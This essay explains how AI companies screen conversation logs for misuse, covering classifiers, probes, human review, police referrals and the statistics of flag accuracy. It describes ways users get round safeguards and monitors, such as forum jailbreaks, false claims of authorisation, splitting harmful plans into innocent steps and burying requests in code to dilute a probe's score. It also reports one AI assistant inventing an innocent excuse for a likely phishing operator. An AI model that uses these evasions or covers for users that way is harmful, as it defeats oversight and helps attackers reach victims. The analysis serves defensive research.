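# Inferring misuse from AI conversation logs when the outcomes cannot be seen

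## What do AI companies infer from conversation logs, and what can they not see?

Companies that offer AI chatbots keep conversation logs, which record what users type, what the AI answers, and account details such as the time of writing and the account's history. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, search their logs for misuse, meaning the use of an AI system to cause or prepare harm, such as a fraud, a hacking campaign or a shooting. The logs contain far too much text for people to read it all. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models take in and produce. Software therefore scans the logs first, and people review some of what it flags.

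AI companies run a quick check on every conversation and look more closely at the ones it flags, much as doctors and airports screen people. A doctor who sees a shadow on an X-ray can take a biopsy. A company that finds an alarming conversation can read more of the log, but the log ends when the user closes the window. It may suggest the user's intent (what they mean to do with the answer) but doesn't establish it, and it usually doesn't show the outcome (what happened in the world afterwards). Companies still have to decide how to respond, and they close accounts and sometimes call the police based on what they infer.

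### One conversation, from flag to referral

Suppose a man asks ChatGPT, over three evenings, how people have smuggled weapons past the guards at concert halls. On the third evening, he names a hall in his city and asks when its guards change shift. ChatGPT declines. He asks again, this time saying it is for the plot of a novel.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, a post of 28 April 2026, makes it fairly clear what would happen next. Automated systems check both content and behaviour. Some look for known items. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, and blocklists catch entries on a list. Neither would help much with this man, who has uploaded nothing and used no forbidden word. That leaves classifiers, which score text or activity for signs of misuse, and reasoning models, which work through a text at some length before giving a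 verdict. A score above some threshold produces a flag, a decision that the conversation or account looks like misuse.

The shift-change question would look innocent on its own. OpenAI writes in the April post that a message may seem harmless while the pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something worse. In October 2025, the company described a similar approach to organised misuse, based on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*.

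The flag goes to a trained reviewer, who reads the exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant behaviour over time. OpenAI says it includes this step because automated systems may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The reviewer can dismiss the flag or give it low priority, find a violation, or pass the case up for more detailed review. In OpenAI's wording, the reviewer determines whether the activity violates policy "and/or" indicates that the user may carry out an act of violence. A careful reviewer can usually answer the first question by comparing the text with the policy, but the second requires predicting what a stranger will do.

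If the reviewer finds an offence that calls for a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately, and it may also ban the man's other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones. He can appeal. According to OpenAI's policy page *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, the company can also take milder measures, such as warnings and limits on access, and its choice depends partly on the severity of the violation and any earlier violations.

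OpenAI investigates cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the overall level of risk. When investigators see an "imminent and credible" risk to others, OpenAI refers the user to the police on its own initiative. It deliberately keeps its criteria flexible, so it can refer a user who hasn't specified a target, a means and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The man with the concert hall has come close to specifying all three, but this is little evidence that he plans an attack, because a novelist would need the same details.

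Two later changes let the software act sooner. On 30 October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). In November, the company added warning screens and a 24-hour suspension for users who try to get material that sexualises children.

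Very few conversations reach the police. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but nobody outside the company can work out what share of flags or users that represents. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many conversations or users were behind the figure, or how many arrests or charges there were.

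Anthropic's system has most of the same parts, arranged slightly differently. Its classifiers are Claude models that the company has instructed or specially trained for the job, and several can run at once, each checking for one kind of harm. If one detects a likely attempt to write spam or malware, Anthropic can intervene during the conversation by adding instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, by stopping the reply altogether. Anthropic issues warnings and closes accounts later, based on patterns. For hacking and some other kinds of activity, software summarizes each interaction and then examines the summaries together, since an operation may look like a violation only in aggregate. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, business customers who reach Claude through their own software get warnings when violations across the whole account pass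 a threshold. A team of investigators handles the most serious cases and also follows leads from outside partners and public sources. They identify the person behind an account "where the evidence allows", according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*.

### Four claims that a flag can stand for

By the time OpenAI closes the man's account, a classifier, a reviewer and perhaps an investigator have all flagged his conversation as misuse, but the flag may have meant something different each time. It can mean that the text is dangerous, that the user broke a rule, that the user intends harm, or that harm followed. People move from one of these claims to the next without noticing, and the concert-hall conversation shows how much they can overlook when they do.

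Suppose the man trains security guards. An account of how weapons have got past guards is dangerous because an attacker could use it to hurt people. But the man has broken no rule by asking for one. OpenAI allows questions about violence for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, and tries to leave operational detail out of the answers.

Suppose he really is a novelist, and the refusal annoys him enough that he pastes in a trick from an internet forum for getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. OpenAI's rules forbid this, so a reviewer who upholds the flag is right that he broke a rule, even though he only wants to finish his chapter.

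Or he may want revenge because the hall dismissed him last month. His intent is then real, but a week later he has cooled off, failed to get a weapon, or been talked out of it by his sister, and no one is hurt. The last claim would be true only if an attack took place. He could have typed nearly the same words in all of these versions.

The claims also do not always build on one another, because a user can break a rule without any dangerous text in the conversation. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, but the grounds for a ban include breaches of the terms of service and use from a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude, so the figure is not a count of people with bad intentions. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that in the figures the company publishes under EU law,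 one piece of content can appear as several actions, and warnings are included in the category for suspensions of service. Such totals measure only roughly how often a company enforced its rules.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) assesses how likely people are to misuse an AI system using three questions: whether the system can do a harmful thing at all, how well it does it, and whether anyone actually uses it that way. Researchers can study the first two in a laboratory without real users, and the results are relevant to whether a text is dangerous. Actual use is harder to study because the people concerned try to hide what they do. The cases that come to light are therefore a skewed sample, and Goldstein and Sastry call these people's skills, resources and intentions "difficult to ascertain".

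### Why the outcome stays out of sight

Most harm happens outside the chat. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one such case that the company could see unusually clearly. A single subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali's capital, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three national mobile networks. Anthropic could read the engineering work in detail, including the removal of a check that would have required a warrant, and it banned the account. But the finished platform runs on local machines with a local AI model, so the ban did not affect it. Anthropic will never see in its logs whom the service watches with the platform or what happens to those people.

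Outcomes are also hard to see because months can pass between a conversation and an act, as they did between OpenAI's ban of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account and the shooting in that Canadian town. A company that checked a week after each flag would record many outcomes as harmless, and some of those records would be wrong because the harm had not happened yet.

Even when harm comes to light, often nobody connects it with a user. A woman who loses her savings to a fake investment adviser usually cannot tell whether a chatbot wrote his messages, let alone which one. An account name can also point to the wrong person. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media with Claude's help, and for a month he ran the whole campaign on stolen API keys, the credentials that connect a customer's software to Claude. His tool rotated the keys so that his traffic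 blended with that of their rightful owners. An investigator who relied on the account name alone would have suspected a victim of the theft. Anthropic therefore grades some of its attributions by confidence. For example, it has only medium confidence that a contractor rather than a state body ran one operation that monitored Chinese dissidents.

The hardest problem is that acting on a flag changes what happens next. Rijo describes a case in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, where authorities arrested a 36-year-old farmer and accused him of having talked with ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI had told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to keep away from his son. He denies guilt through his lawyer, who also objects that investigators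 received only his client's messages and none of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI linked to a report of the arrest to support its statement that referrals are disrupting violent plots. This referral may have disrupted one, but if no attack ever comes, no later event can show whether the arrest prevented a killing or the man would never have killed anyone. A ban creates the same problem to a lesser degree, and the user may also continue with another company's chatbot, where the first company cannot see what they do.

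When an AI agent carries out a break-in itself, running commands on the victim's systems, the log shows part of the harm. This let Anthropic report that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Even then, the company can't see everything. At an energy company, the same operators claimed that they could control the current in customers' car chargers, and Anthropic reports this only as their claim. The well-documented cases are also a selection. Anthropic warns that the operations in its report are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". Its separate study of 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking included only bans with enough detail to assess.

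### Counting right and wrong flags

This matters because every standard measure of a screen's accuracy compares its results with the truth. The 1,000 conversations below are invented, so we can assume the truth about each one is known.

| | Misuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all conversations that are truly misuse, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of true misuse that the screen flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, 45 of 900, which makes 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 80 of 125, or 64%. People often mix up the last two. This screen leaves 95% of harmless conversations alone, and yet more than a third of its flags are wrong. (The base rate of 10% is there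 to keep the arithmetic readable; at much lower rates, with the same screen, precision drops steeply.)

Precision can also rise while sensitivity stays the same. OpenAI released a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse in November 2026. In early tests with partner companies, it raised 48% fewer flags than the old tool and caught the same number of abusive images, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). If the old tool raised 100 flags and 20 were right, the new one would raise 52 with 20 right, so precision would rise from 20% to about 38%. This is consistent with the report that flagged images were twice as likely to be abusive. The test was possible because the image itself is illegal, so a qualified person can generally tell whether a flag was correct by looking at the image, without knowing what the uploader was planning.

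The table is harder to fill in for conversations like the one about the concert hall, starting with the bottom row. In the process that OpenAI describes, reviewers read conversations that have already been flagged, so they do not see cases like the 20 that the screen missed, and sensitivity cannot be calculated without those. User reports and outside tips reveal some of them, but nobody knows what fraction.

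The column headings are also a problem, because "misuse" has to mean one of the four claims. Suppose the 80 correct flags are correct because those users broke a rule. Of those 80 users, 30 meant harm and 2 of the 30 went on to cause it, while the other 45 flagged users were harmless in every sense. The same 125 flags then have a precision of 64% as findings about rules, 24% as findings about intent and 1.6% as predictions of harm. A company could get a fair estimate of the 64% by having careful people reread its flags, but to estimate the 1.6% it would have to find out what all 125 users did next.

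## How much does a prompt and its answer reveal about intent?

Two people ask a chatbot to write a text message in which a bank warns a customer about a suspicious payment and gives a number to call. One plans to send it to 5,000 strangers, and the other trains office staff to spot scams and wants it for a slide. If their requests match word for word and the AI gives both the same answer, nobody can tell the scammer from the trainer by reading only those two prompt-output pairs (each a user's message and the AI's reply). A better classifier would not help, because any rule applied to identical text will flag both people or neither.

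*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to an AI's refusals, pairs the same question with different motives. One question was how to make fire without matches. In one version the person asking is getting ready for a camping trip, and in the other they are planning something illegal in a remote area and may need to burn the evidence. The researchers had to describe the motive separately because it can't be inferred from the question.

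Real requests are rarely identical, and small differences in what people ask for can make one explanation more likely than another. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a signal appears in true misuse than in harmless use:

likelihood ratio = share of misuse that shows the signal ÷ share of harmless use that shows it

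A ratio of 1 means the signal is equally common in misuse and harmless conversations, so it does not help distinguish them. For a flag, the two shares are the sensitivity and the false positive rate. The screen in the invented table above flagged 80% of misuse and 5% of harmless conversations, so its flags have a ratio of 16.

The result depends heavily on which harmless users the scammers are compared with. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of scammers and 25% of people who train staff to spot scams ask for a fake bank message. The ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.25, or 1.2, which is very weak evidence that someone who asks is a scammer. If only 1 in 1,000 other harmless users asks for one, the ratio for scammers compared with those users is 300.

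A company has to screen all its users together. If trainers make up 500 of every 100,000 harmless users, 125 of them ask for the message, and so do about 100 of the other 99,500. That is 225 in 100,000, or 0.225%, and the ratio comes to about 130. The signal now looks strong, and it does separate scammers from the general public. But more than half of the harmless people who send this request are trainers, and between them and the scammers the ratio is still 1.2. (Nor does a ratio alone give the chance that a particular user is a scammer, which also depends on how rare scammers are.)

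To get further, the company needs a signal that differs between scammers and trainers. Suppose that, among people who asked for the message, 40% of scammers then paste in a long list of phone numbers, while only 2% of trainers do so, to run a drill. This second signal has a ratio of 20, so the two signals together have a ratio of 1.2 × 20, or 24. Multiplying works here because the 40% and the 2% count only people who had already asked for the message. If two signals tended to occur together and were measured separately, multiplying their ratios would count some of the evidence twice.

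To calculate a real ratio, a researcher would need conversations from both groups and the truth about each user. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, had only the conversations, but these show how much the groups overlap. The researchers found 14,727 prompts about digital security and privacy in a public collection of real chats and read 450 of them closely. In 31, the user wanted help with an attack or a way around some restriction. In 18, the user wanted to counter a fraud, for instance with a reply that would waste a scammer's time. One user told the AI to act as a security consultant and list 100 browser exploits "so we can review and fix them". Kim and colleagues discuss this prompt among the harmful requests because an attacker could use the list. That is a fair judgement about the text, but they could not know who had asked. The harmful requests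 also include one from someone who wanted to open a private browsing window that their organisation had disabled. The 31 prompts are 6.9% of the sample, but this is not a rate of misuse, because the researchers took 50 prompts from each of nine topics, however common the topic was, and left out conversations already marked as toxic.

### Where the text settles the matter in cybersecurity

In mid-2026 Anthropic published a detailed list of what the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model should and should not block. Two of the list's four categories cover dual-use requests, which can serve harmful or legitimate ends.

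| Category | Examples | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, tampering with logs | The request itself |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Who is asking, and who authorised the work |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Mostly the request, sometimes the context |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, taking malware apart to study it, news and education | The request itself |

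The text of a request to write ransomware is enough to decide whether Claude should help, but not to establish what the user wants. Anthropic prohibits such work because attackers would gain far more from it than defenders. Yet it acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, including ways to avoid detection and to move data out of a network. A security tester who asks for one of these would be blocked just as a thief would, and a company that treated the block as proof of bad intent would misjudge the tester.

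Penetration testers try to break into a system, with its owner's permission, to find the weak points before a criminal does. They gain access, give themselves more privileges and move from machine to machine, much as an intruder would. Anthropic writes that the difference is context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The log usually doesn't include the contract that would show this, and anyone can claim to have one. Anthropic therefore meant Fable 5 to block this work for everyone until the company had a better way to limit access to people it could trust.

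Alarming words don't reliably show which of these categories a request belongs to. It is benign for an analyst to paste in a whole computer virus and ask how it works. A short, polite request to copy files to another server may be prohibited if the files are stolen. Low-risk requests tend to be defensive, but Anthropic blocks many of them anyway as a safety margin.

The limits on what a model will answer also change. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version of the model is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though it still passes penetration testing and exploit writing to the company's Opus models. A developer whose search for a flaw triggered the classifier in August could get an answer from the new model in September, even though their plans had not changed.

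Companies have started to check authorisation outside the chat when it determines whether a request is misuse. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone patching a program or someone planning to attack it. Much depends on whether the code is the user's, which a reader cannot verify from the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the resulting programme is for defensive work on systems that customers own, operate or have explicit permission to test.

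Anthropic has a similar programme, which it expanded to three levels of access in October, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). According to Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own testing team, if it wants to do offensive work, must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These checks give Anthropic evidence that a prompt cannot, because a criminal can copy a tester's wording much more easily than they can fake a tester's certificates and employer. But the checks don't verify every later request. An approved tester can still go beyond what the client agreed to, and a thief can take over an approved account.

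### Fraud, biology and violent stories

In fraud cases, the text often reveals even less about intent. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that mostly used ChatGPT to translate, write messages and produce social media posts. One scam centre also used it to draw up schedules and allocate desks and dormitory places. An advertisement for a fake investment firm can read the same as one for a real firm, so a reader would have to look outside the log to tell whether it is fraudulent.

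Potential victims paste scam messages into ChatGPT to ask whether the messages are real. OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* puts these checks at around 15 million messages a month, and OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. If a classifier for scam language flagged both uses at the same rate, it would flag up to three attempts to identify a scam for every attempt to commit one. Some requests reveal more about intent. In one operation, scammers pasted in what appeared to be their targets' replies and asked ChatGPT to continue the conversation as an invented investment expert.

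Biologists and people who want to make weapons may need to do some of the same work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Anthropic also warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. It considers the possible harm so great that at launch it blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model.

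In August 2026 the company rewrote the classifier's rules to let through more everyday questions about health and education. In its tests, the change reduced the number of biology questions passed to the other model by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off limits in Fable 5. A biology block in such a system mainly reflects the subject of a question and provides very little information about the person who asked it.

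A request for a murder scene is little evidence that the user wants to hurt anyone, because people write thrillers without wishing anyone harm, and the scene may be all they want from the AI. A request for detail that the story doesn't need is somewhat better evidence. The man in the concert-hall example asked about the guards' hours at a real hall when he could have made them up for his novel. His question is stronger evidence than a request for a violent scene, but still weak.

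News can quickly change how strongly a question suggests bad intent. After a bombing, many people who have never thought about explosives will ask how the bomb worked. Attackers may ask as often as before, but a larger share of harmless users now ask too, so the likelihood ratio falls. A classifier trained on conversations from before the bombing would treat the question as stronger evidence of misuse than it now is.

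### What the rest of the log adds

The AI's answer shows what help the user received, which helps in judging how dangerous the exchange was. It can also be essential for understanding the user. "Yes, do the second one" could mean almost anything without the reply before it, and the AI may have proposed the idea that the user accepts. So the lawyer in the Brazilian case had a point when he objected that investigators had only his client's half of the conversation. After a refusal, some users drop the subject, while others explain themselves or try again. These reactions can be evidence of intent, though a novelist annoyed by the refusal may be as persistent as an attacker.

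The topic of most prompts is clear without the surrounding text. Kim and colleagues checked 100 conversations containing 171 security prompts and found only 10 that needed the surrounding text to be recognized as concerning security. It is harder to tell whether the user wants to attack or defend, and other conversations can help a great deal with that.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT to extract usernames from text, add links and format data for a worksheet, which are ordinary office tasks. The same accounts also asked it to polish internal work reports, which showed how the operators of a covert influence campaign were trying to stay hidden. Those reports made the worksheet requests look like part of the campaign.

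Sometimes the decisive evidence comes from outside the AI company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a grey zone of tasks such as translating a text or building a website. In one group of Korean-language accounts, each account specialised in a task, such as converting browser extensions or setting up a private network. On their own, many of these requests could have come from ordinary developers. OpenAI connected the group with hacking partly because its activity overlapped with a security firm's report on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions, but it could not establish who the operators were. In a separate case, someone had reportedly sent phishing emails from the address used to register a ChatGPT account, which the chats alone would not have shown.

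OpenAI has tried to make ChatGPT itself use more context. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can draw on them in a later conversation for a limited time.

The company tested the changes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, and counted how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. The scores improved as follows:

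| Where the signs of risk appeared | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI gave the improvements without the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves a 40% failure rate, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10%. More importantly, the scores measure how often ChatGPT responds safely, not how often it judges a user's intent correctly. If someone asks for dangerous details after a string of worrying messages, ChatGPT may be right to withhold them even if the person is harmless. A model that only became more cautious would also score higher on this test.

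OpenAI found that the quality of replies in everyday chats stayed broadly the same, so the gain probably isn't due to ChatGPT becoming more cautious in general. But everyday chats are an easy test of judgement. A better one would include harmless conversations that look alarming, such as those of crime writers and worried relatives, and count how often ChatGPT treated them as dangerous. The summaries can also introduce errors. Over more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistake in a summary can carry over into the user's next conversation.

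A longer conversation history does not always make intent clearer. Someone who has used a chatbot daily for two years has probably typed something that would look bad next to today's question. The history at any one company is also incomplete. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, so one company may see only the translations and another only the code.

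### Chat logs that hackers left exposed

AI companies usually have the conversation but not the facts about the user. In the summer of 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published an analysis of logs from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Hackers had accidentally left the files exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. Talos often had facts about the users as well, because it could compare the logs with other material the hackers had left behind, such as stolen data and working attack tools.

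One Turkish-speaking operator had installed cryptocurrency miners on other people's machines. The operator's records listed up to 582 connected miners, and payments had reached the operator's wallet, so there is little doubt about the purpose. But the recovered conversations contain no evidence that the AI helped build or deploy the mining tools. In one typical message, the operator asked the AI to find out why a login service was returning an error. Anyone who runs a website might ask the same, and a reviewer who saw only that exchange would have had no reason to flag it.

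In another case, a user who wanted tools to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic said at first that they were for testing a home network's protection. Later, the user complained that bots were not connecting properly, mentioned Android televisions, and turned out to control nearly 2,000 of them. The AI began to object, but it had already supplied the basic tools before this evidence appeared.

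A third user was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses, and told the AI that the addresses belonged to former members of the user's own site. The AI had earlier called the plan "phishing-adjacent", but it accepted this account. It also suggested an innocent reason, which the user had not given, why the lists carried the names of other businesses. Cisco Talos found forum posts and blogs from 2009 to 2011 that described the site as one that harvested people's contacts without their consent. A reviewer who read only the end of this conversation would have found a reassuring explanation, and might not have noticed that the AI had come up with part of it.

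Experts at Cisco Talos could not always determine a user's intent, even with far more material than a single prompt and its answer. They had 64 sessions from a Brazilian Portuguese speaker who was testing the security of shops, health care sites and other services. Some evidence, including test spreadsheets and a report attributed to a security company, pointed to real consultancy work. But the user also acknowledged that one server did not belong to the target, and later tested passwords against it. Talos writes more generally that it is difficult to know whether people in such cases work for a client or have invented one to get the AI to cooperate.

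These logs are valuable, but they can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio. In them, criminals often claim to own the systems they are working on or to have permission, but honest testers make the same claims. To measure how much such a claim reveals about intent, Talos would have needed comparable logs from honest testers. Its sample also consists of people careless enough to leave their files in the open. More careful users, who may disguise their purpose better or split the work into parts that look harmless, are less likely to appear in it.

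### Plain statements and recorded actions

Many users do not hide their intent. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. One hacker in the Talos collection gave an AI agent the standing identity of "Alex, a black-hat pentester" (a black-hat hacker is one who breaks the law). Few harmless users would write such things about real targets, so the likelihood ratio is high. Consistent with this, Anthropic's verification programme bars any request with stated malicious intent at every level of access.

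People find stated intent easy to recognise. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of prompts in which the task stays the same but the apparent purpose changes from benign to ambiguous to malicious. Four human annotators accepted every benign and malicious prompt as a valid example of its kind, and nearly 98% of the ambiguous ones. The high acceptance rates are partly due to earlier filtering, in which a language model removed sets with unclear intent.

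AI models handled the differences less consistently. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers about equally often on average, but GPT-5.4 was more often safe on all three versions of the same task. Rewording an ambiguous prompt without changing its meaning could also turn a safe answer into an unsafe one. Uppaal and colleagues measured the models' answers, not their ability to infer intent, and the stated purpose in their data is true by construction, whereas a real user can choose whichever version gets the best answer.

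A reviewer can check what a user says against the actions recorded in an agent's log. A Chinese-speaking user in the Talos collection repeatedly told an AI assistant that the work was for a capture-the-flag contest, in which hackers break into practice systems. But across two long sessions the assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions, and the targets appeared to be live services, including streams from surveillance cameras. It found recordings that ran for almost a full day. A reviewer could see from the addresses and the results that the contest story was probably false.

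Recorded actions can also count in a user's favour. Another person's workspace was built around a private programme on Bugcrowd, a platform where companies pay outsiders to report flaws. The instructions listed which systems the AI could test and which were off limits, and the work produced more than 40 documented findings with draft reports. Cisco Talos concluded that the person appeared to be a legitimate researcher. An AI company with the same log could ask Bugcrowd whether the permission was real, which would be more informative than rereading the prompts.

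## How accurate are automated misuse classifiers, and against what standard?

A company can't check with a client or a bug-hunting platform before it judges each conversation, so it usually relies on a classifier for the first decision. Researchers measure a classifier's accuracy by running it on conversations already labelled harmful or harmless and counting how often its flags match the labels. These labels are the reference standard, which the researchers treat as the truth. On some tests, the best recent classifiers flag more than 90% of the conversations labelled harmful. But the labels describe only what someone typed or what an AI did, not what the user did afterwards.

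### Three kinds of classifier

Some classifiers are language models that have been fine-tuned, or trained further on labelled examples, to give a harm score instead of a chat reply. To build its constitutional classifiers, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules about which requests and answers are acceptable on a subject such as chemical weapons. It then uses language models to generate examples of acceptable and unacceptable conversations, and trains the classifier on them. Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are also fine-tuned and come ready-made for other developers to use.

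A company can instead give a general-purpose model its policy and a conversation, and ask whether the conversation breaks the policy. This needs no training data, but the wording of the question can affect the answer. In *Not Everything Is Online Grooming*, Prosser and Edwards (2024) gave six models of the time excerpts from real chats that did not involve grooming. The models reported false risks more often when the question mentioned grooming than when it only asked whether someone was at risk. For example, Claude 3 Opus treated a girl's liking for Justin Bieber's music as a sign that she was seeking male approval.

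The third kind, a probe, does not work from the text directly. When a language model processes a token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe turns these into a harm score, and the simplest version does so with one formula:

harm score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations at one token. The weights w₁, w₂ and the constant b come from training on labelled examples, and the function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The model already computes its activations to write an answer, so the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

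A probe scores every token, so its designers need a rule for combining the scores, and a bad rule can make the probe useless. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested many probes that Google DeepMind had trained to spot requests for help with hacking. One took the average score over the whole prompt. It missed 14% of short harmful requests, but 99% of those that the researchers had buried in huge amounts of computer code, because the harmless code lowered the average. Another relied on the highest-scoring tokens. It missed none of the buried requests but flagged 82% of harmless prompts of the same length. The better designs checked for a short stretch of text with high scores.

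Companies often combine the methods. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, a probe screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a fine-tuned classifier. The final score is a weighted mix of the two scores. It did better than either score alone, partly because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

### A probe against a text monitor

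*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues), published by the AI company Reflection AI in November 2026, compares a probe with prompted language models, using 6,282 sessions in which AI agents worked on computer tasks. About half the sessions came from deployment data. Most of the rest came from automated red teaming, in which one AI plays an attacker and tries to get another to misbehave. Outside vendors supplied the remainder.

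The researchers divided each session into chunks, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation. They then compared their probe with several text monitors, including Kimi K3, a general-purpose model with a prompt that set out the policy on hacking. They set each threshold on a separate group of sessions, so that the probe and the monitor would each flag at most 5% of the harmless ones. On the test sessions, the results were as follows:

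| | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions flagged | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe leads Kimi K3 by 20 percentage points on chunks but by only 1.5 points on whole sessions. The chunk result matters to a company that wants to interrupt an answer as it becomes harmful. A company deciding which accounts to review mainly needs to know whether a session contains misuse at all, and the two perform similarly on that task. The gap widens if the company can tolerate fewer false alarms. With thresholds set to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 80.2% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 64.9%.

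Another language model, acting as a judge, produced the labels by answering a series of questions about each chunk, such as whether the technique was purely defensive or could also be used in an attack. The probe was trained on more than a million of this judge's labels, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt and one attempt at each chunk. Some of the probe's lead may therefore come from reproducing the judge's labeling patterns, including its mistakes.

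The judge also left some chunks unlabelled because its verdicts on them were inconsistent, and the researchers excluded these chunks from the scores. This makes the training data cleaner, but it also makes the test easier. For example, the test could omit a request to break into a client's server when the log contains no contract.

Some of the remaining labels were also wrong. The researchers read chunks from harmful sessions that the probe had flagged but the judge had labeled harmless, and many appeared to be harmful. The probe may be somewhat better than its score in these cases, but the researchers did not change the labels, so the size of the effect is unknown.

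### One alarm, two verdicts

If a user asks an AI agent to write ransomware and the agent refuses, Alfano and colleagues would count a flag on the session as correct because the request was harmful. The same flag would be a false alarm under a benchmark published a month earlier.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, a user splits a harmful plan into steps that look innocent. In others, the harmful instruction comes from outside, for example in an email that the agent opens, and the user may know nothing about it. The benchmark tests whether a monitor notices the agent doing harm, so a transcript counts as harmless if the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, even monitors told to judge only the agent's actions flagged between 28% and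 48% of these refusals. This standard suits a company that wants to stop its AI from doing damage, but a company looking for people who might try again elsewhere would want to see the refused requests too.

Pramod and colleagues' main results were much better. They report the AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful transcript higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached about 0.95 on the split-up plans and 0.99 on the instructions from outside. A monitor that read the same messages but judged the intent behind the tasks scored 0.96 on the plans and only 0.52 on the outside instructions.

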